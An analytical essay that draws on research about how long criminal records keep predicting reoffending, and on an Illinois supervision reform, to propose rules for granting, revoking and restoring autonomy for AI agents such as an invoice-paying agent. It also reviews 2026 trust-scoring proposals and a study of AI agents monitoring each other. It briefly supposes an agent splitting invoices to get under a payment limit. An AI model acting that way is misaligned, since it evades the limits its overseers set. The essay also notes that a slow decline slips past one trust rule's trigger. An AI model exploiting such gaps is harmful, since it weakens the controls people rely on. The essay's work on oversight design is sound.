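Most people who reoffend after prison do so quickly. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, cite two studies of released American prisoners in which about two-thirds of those arrested again within three years were arrested in the first year. They also cite a study that followed 962 people with felony convictions in Essex County, New Jersey, for over 20 years and found that about 30% were never arrested again. Of those who stayed out of trouble for ten years, 3.3% had a new conviction in the next ten.

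The longer people go without reoffending, the lower their average risk becomes, partly because people change. They grow older, marry or find steady work, all of which are associated with less crime. But the average risk would fall even if nobody changed, because the people most likely to reoffend do so early and are then no longer counted among those with clean records.

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison, half with a 40% chance of arrest each year and half with a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 22.5% of the group are arrested. Among those with no arrests after four years, 9.8% are arrested in the fifth. Among those with no arrests after ten years, 5.4% are arrested in the eleventh. The rate falls even though no one's risk has changed, because by then almost all the high-risk people have been arrested and are no longer counted.

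Only this sorting effect applies to an AI agent whose model stays the same. A long clean record can show that the agent was reliable all along, but the agent doesn't mature. If it misread an unusual invoice layout in March and has made no mistakes since, it will probably misread the next invoice with that layout.

### When an old record stops predicting

Blumstein and Nakamura, of Carnegie Mellon University, studied how long a person must go without a new arrest before an employer can ignore an old one. They used New York State records to follow about 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980 and looked for new arrests over the following decades.

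Their measure was the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone with a clean record so far will have an arrest in the next period. To find the rate for the sixth year, for example, a researcher takes only the people with five clean years and counts how many have an arrest in the sixth. Blumstein and Nakamura then compared the hazard rate with the arrest rate for everyone of the same age. The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) gives their results:

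| First arrest | Age at the time | Clean years until risk matched the general population |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 16 | 8.5 |
| Robbery | 18 | 7.7 |
| Robbery | 20 | 4.4 |
| Aggravated assault | 18 | 4.3 |
| Burglary | 18 | 3.8 |

The general population is a fairly easy standard to meet because it includes people with several arrests, so Blumstein and Nakamura also compared their group with people who had never been arrested. The group's hazard rate never quite falls to the level of people with no arrests. An employer therefore has to decide how much extra risk to accept, and accepting less means waiting longer.

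Other studies give similar periods. *Enduring risk* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2007) used police records of people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, and found little or no difference in risk between people with a record and people without one once the record was about seven years old. In another of their studies, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Megan Kurlychek*, the two groups' risks were similar but not identical after six to seven years. A study of Dutch conviction records, summarised by the National Institute of Corrections, put the period at about ten years for young first offenders.

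Sedgewick (2010) objects that there is no universal rule for how small a difference in hazard rates must be for two job applicants to count as similar. The critique appears on the website of a trade association with an interest in background checks, but the point is sound. The data can show how much extra risk remains after seven years, but whether an employer should accept it is a matter of judgment.

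The New York results also cover only people first arrested in one state in 1980, a peak year for crime. They would miss a later arrest in New Jersey, and they don't show how long Ray Dolan, who has several convictions, would need to stay clean. His supervision will end long before he has seven clean years, so the practical question is how much safety each extra month provides.

### Shorter supervision in Illinois

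Illinois has no parole board that can release prisoners early. People serve a fixed term and then a period of supervision whose length depends on the class of their crime. On December 6, 2022, the state cut this period from 12 months to six for most people with less serious felonies (classes 3 and 4) and kept it at 12 months for the more serious classes 1 and 2.

Brinkman and colleagues used classes 1 and 2 as a comparison group, because if something else had changed at the same time, such as parole officers becoming stricter, it should have affected both groups. They studied 4,366 people who left prison between June 2022 and June 2023, excluding those released in the rest of December, when it was unclear which rule applied.

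| Returned to prison within a year | Released before the change | Released in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 3 and 4, supervision halved | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 points |
| Classes 1 and 2, supervision unchanged | 20.6% | 22.4% | +1.8 points |

By these figures, the reform lowered returns by 8.8 points. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier prison terms, Brinkman and colleagues put the reduction at roughly 10 points, or 45% of the earlier rate. Almost all of the reduction came from fewer technical revocations. Returns for new crimes did not change significantly, and the largest estimated rise was 0.7 points.

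That is surprising, because people who avoid revocation are free to commit crimes they couldn't have committed in prison. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that supervision may make police more likely to detect crimes, or may interfere with work and other lawful activity. Reducing supervision would have weakened either effect.

The researchers also checked whether the prison records were missing crimes. They matched 1,784 people released to Cook County, which includes Chicago, with the county's court records and found no significant change in new felony convictions. The rate of misdemeanour charges hardly changed either. This makes it less likely that the reform caused a rise in minor crime like the one Rose found in North Carolina.

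Brinkman and colleagues then built a statistical model of the risks of technical revocation and of return for a new crime, and simulated three lengths of supervision for classes 3 and 4:

| Simulated result within 15 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any return to prison | 24% | 14.6% | 10% |
| Technical revocation | 15.4% | 7% | 2.5% |

In the simulation, returns for new crimes were 8.5% with 12 months of supervision and 7.5% with three. This small fall depends on estimates that were not statistically significant. The three-month results are also the least certain, because the reform did not test that length.

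The size of the main result depends on the comparison group, which had only 1,054 people and whose returns to prison happened to rise. A simple before-and-after comparison of classes 3 and 4 gives a reduction 3.5 to 5 points smaller. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one state and 15 months of follow-up. Still, every version of the analysis shows fewer returns to prison, and none shows a significant rise in crime.

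The second six months of supervision therefore seem to have added little safety for this group. The first few months may have added more, because risk is highest then. Grant and McIntyre found that supervision in England and Wales reduced reoffending most in the first four weeks.

### Ending federal supervision early

Illinois shortened supervision for a whole class of people, but federal judges can end it case by case. After a year, a judge may end supervised release if the person's conduct and the interest of justice warrant it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supervised Release Amendment* (2025), in force since November 2025, advises judges to assess whether the person still needs supervision. It also encourages courts to review the conditions with the probation service after release, and to let victims comment before ending a condition that concerns them. A judge can also extend the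 term if it was originally set below the legal maximum.

Courts have more cases to review than before. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) reports that judges imposed supervised release on 83% of people sentenced in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 75% in 2018. A review after release lets judges correct terms they set years earlier. The rule allows them to end supervision but doesn't require them to consider it on any particular date.

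Comparing the arrest rates of people whose supervision ended early with those of people who stayed on it is a poor way to judge whether early termination is safe, because judges tend to end supervision for people who are already doing well. Suppose a judge ends supervision early for 30 of 100 people. If it had continued, 10% of those 30 would have had a new arrest, compared with 25% of the other 70. Even if ending supervision raised the risk for the 30 to 15%, their arrest rate would still be well below the others' 25%. A researcher could do better by comparing similar people whose judges differ in how readily they end supervision, or by studying a rule that applies to everyone, as in Illinois.

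The same problem affects AI agents. If a company gives more autonomy to its best agents, they will make fewer mistakes than the others whether or not its promotion rule is good. The company could test the rule by promoting a random half of the agents that qualify, having a clerk keep approving the others' work for another month, and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

### What survives a new version

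Seven clean years count in a person's favor because the same person lived through all of them. If the vendor replaces the model in the invoice agent, Ray's counterpart, the new model will have made none of the payments already in the log.

The previous model's record is still useful, since its rate of misconduct was on average as good a forecast of the new model's rate as the replays that Williams and colleagues ran. But the old record can't predict a change, so a reasonable compromise is to count it only partly.

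Suppose the old version made 3,000 clean payments and the new one has made 700. By the 3/n rule, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.43% if the company ignores the old payments and 0.08% if it counts them in full. If it counts ten old payments as one new one, the rate is 0.3%. The discount of ten is a guess, but the company could improve it by checking how much the failure rate changed after the vendor's earlier updates.

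Other changes affect different parts of the record:

| Change | What still counts | What starts again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Past breaches, as test cases; the vendor's record of reporting faults | Most of the clean payments |
| New tool, such as the power to edit bank details | Payments that don't involve the tool, after a short retest | Everything the tool makes possible |
| New setting, such as foreign suppliers | Payments to existing suppliers | Payments to the new ones |
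| New monitor | The old logs, once the new monitor has read them | Breach counts from the old monitor |

Past breaches should carry over to a new version more fully than clean payments. If the old version split invoices to avoid the payment limit, the company should assume the new one will too until it has been tested on the same invoices. That test might take an afternoon, whereas a similar assumption about a person could mean years of suspicion, which Blumstein and Nakamura hoped to limit.

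A vendor also has an incentive to present an updated version as the same trusted agent after a good year and as a new product after a bad one. The company can avoid this by deciding before each update how much of the record will carry over.

### Rules for raising and restoring autonomy

Several proposals from 2026 set out when an agent should gain authority and how it should get authority back. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, grant autonomy for one skill at a time, so the invoice agent might pay bills alone while a clerk still approves its emails to suppliers. A skill begins with the agent only observing. It then moves to drafts that a person reviews in full, then to work that takes effect after approval, and finally to independent work under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion has these requirements:

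1. Reviewers correct a smaller share of the latest batch of outputs than they did three batches earlier.
2. That share is at or below a fixed limit.
3. If the company has a reliable quality score, enough of the batch passes it.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

An agent automatically loses autonomy for a skill if corrections become too frequent or its work becomes too unfamiliar. To regain autonomy, the agent must pass the same test again and get a new authorisation.

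A skill that never needed a correction can't improve, so under the formula as written, the first requirement would keep it from ever being promoted. A skill that has just lost autonomy because of many errors could easily meet the same requirement. The company could fix this by dropping the requirement when corrections are already rare.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to check. Their pilot did not test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and one language model graded another's writing. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed, then recovered when the system switched to a different method of producing answers.

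Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also assign trust to skills. Only a person can raise a skill's trust level, though a simple program may lower it after a serious decline. They don't specify how results should otherwise affect the level, and they have not tested the design. Their main measure of a successful rollout is how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, which they check against how often it declines or has to be rolled back. Without that check, hasty promotion would count as success.

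Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, give a complete numerical rule. At each interval, it calculates a readiness score by adding half of a trust rating to 0.3 times a stability rating and subtracting 0.2 times a risk rating. The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The rule then does one of three things:

- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent immediately drops to the level its new score supports.
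- If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level.
- Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 sequences in which the agent's condition suddenly worsened and later recovered. Their rule cut the agent's authority at once, while a symmetric rule, which needed three readings to raise or lower authority, cut it two intervals later. Their rule also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

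The faster recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because it came from about a third of the sequences. In the rest, the two rules recovered at the same time. The measure also records only the first step up, not the return to full authority. Their rule probably often started from a lower level, where the first step up needs a lower score.

The rule has a serious gap when an agent gets worse slowly. Suppose the invoice agent's score falls by 0.03 a week for ten weeks, from 0.60 to 0.30. No single fall exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps its level, although its score now supports only a level two steps lower. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 10 or 20 intervals, their rule never cut authority. Agents held too much authority for 16 to 18 of the 20 intervals of decline, compared with about ten under the symmetric rule. They suggest adding a trigger based on the score itself,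 but have not tested it.

| Proposal | What restores lost authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | The full promotion test and a person's approval | Small pilot that did not test promotion |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision | None |
| Shihab and colleagues | Three good scores in a row for each level | Simulation with no AI agent |

AgentCap's trust score likewise recovers through normal outcomes alone. That is a weakness if the model has not changed, because the agent may be doing well only because the situation that caused the failure hasn't come up again. The companies that paused their own models in 2026 took a better approach and generally required repairs or new tests before restoring access. A company could require the agent to pass a replay of the original failure before its clean record starts to count.

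### How AI agents regain each other's trust

An AI system may also supervise other agents, so it matters how its trust changes with another agent's record. Chen (2026) measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* with a survival game. Four agents each solve one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part or trust it without checking, but any agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, a random agent dies.

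Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen controlled how often the fourth gave wrong answers. Chen compared how often each model made checks with and without memory of earlier games. With memory and a reliable teammate, four of the six models made about 60–85% fewer checks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. Two smaller models cut theirs much less or hardly at all.

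Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. When a teammate failed twice after three good games, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game. The timing of failures mattered more than their number. When two failures came in consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate responsible, compared with 24% when the failures were far apart, even though one of those was more recent.

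A human supervisor should probably do the opposite. Two failures close together may have a single cause, such as one corrupted file, and a long clean period afterwards suggests that the cause has gone. Failures months apart suggest a fault that persists. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore test how the supervising model reacts to different patterns of failure. Constant suspicion isn't safe either. In Chen's game, the model that never learned to trust lost every scenario with an unreliable teammate, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The game used real models, but with only five to ten runs for each condition and rewards specific to the game.

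### An end date or proof of trust

Supervision can end on a fixed date or continue until the person or agent has earned trust. A fixed date protects people from being supervised forever, and the Illinois results suggest that supervision can end fairly early without a measurable rise in crime. But it may also end before the person is ready. Waiting for proof of trustworthiness avoids this problem, but supervision may then never end, because an official who fears blame can always ask for more proof.

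An AI agent has no claim to be left alone comparable to that of a person under supervision, so its permission to make payments without a clerk's approval should expire on a set date unless the company renews it. The company would need to schedule the review in advance so that a missed meeting doesn't delay payments to suppliers.

The review should count checked tasks rather than months, because six months of sitting idle is no evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a week and the clerk checks 100 of them. It would take 30 weeks to collect 3,000 checked payments, enough to put the failure rate below about 0.1% if all are correct. If the vendor replaces the model every 26 weeks and the count restarts each time, the agent will never reach 3,000.

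The company could check more at the beginning instead. If clerks read 500 payments a week, they would reach 3,000 in six weeks and could then read 50 a week until the next update. They would read a total of 4,000 payments instead of 2,600, but the company would have the evidence it wanted for 20 of the 26 weeks. Most of the checking would also come right after a change, when new faults are most likely to appear, much as supervision of people seems to help most soon after release.

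Blumstein and Nakamura's comparison with people of the same age in the general population suggests a standard for the later, lighter checking. The closest equivalent for the agent is a comparison with the clerks who used to do the job. If clerks made mistakes in 0.4% of payments, the agent would need about 750 checked payments without a mistake to show that it was probably no worse. The company could then audit it about as often as it audits its staff. It should ask for more evidence if many copies of the agent are running, because they could all make the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with clerks.
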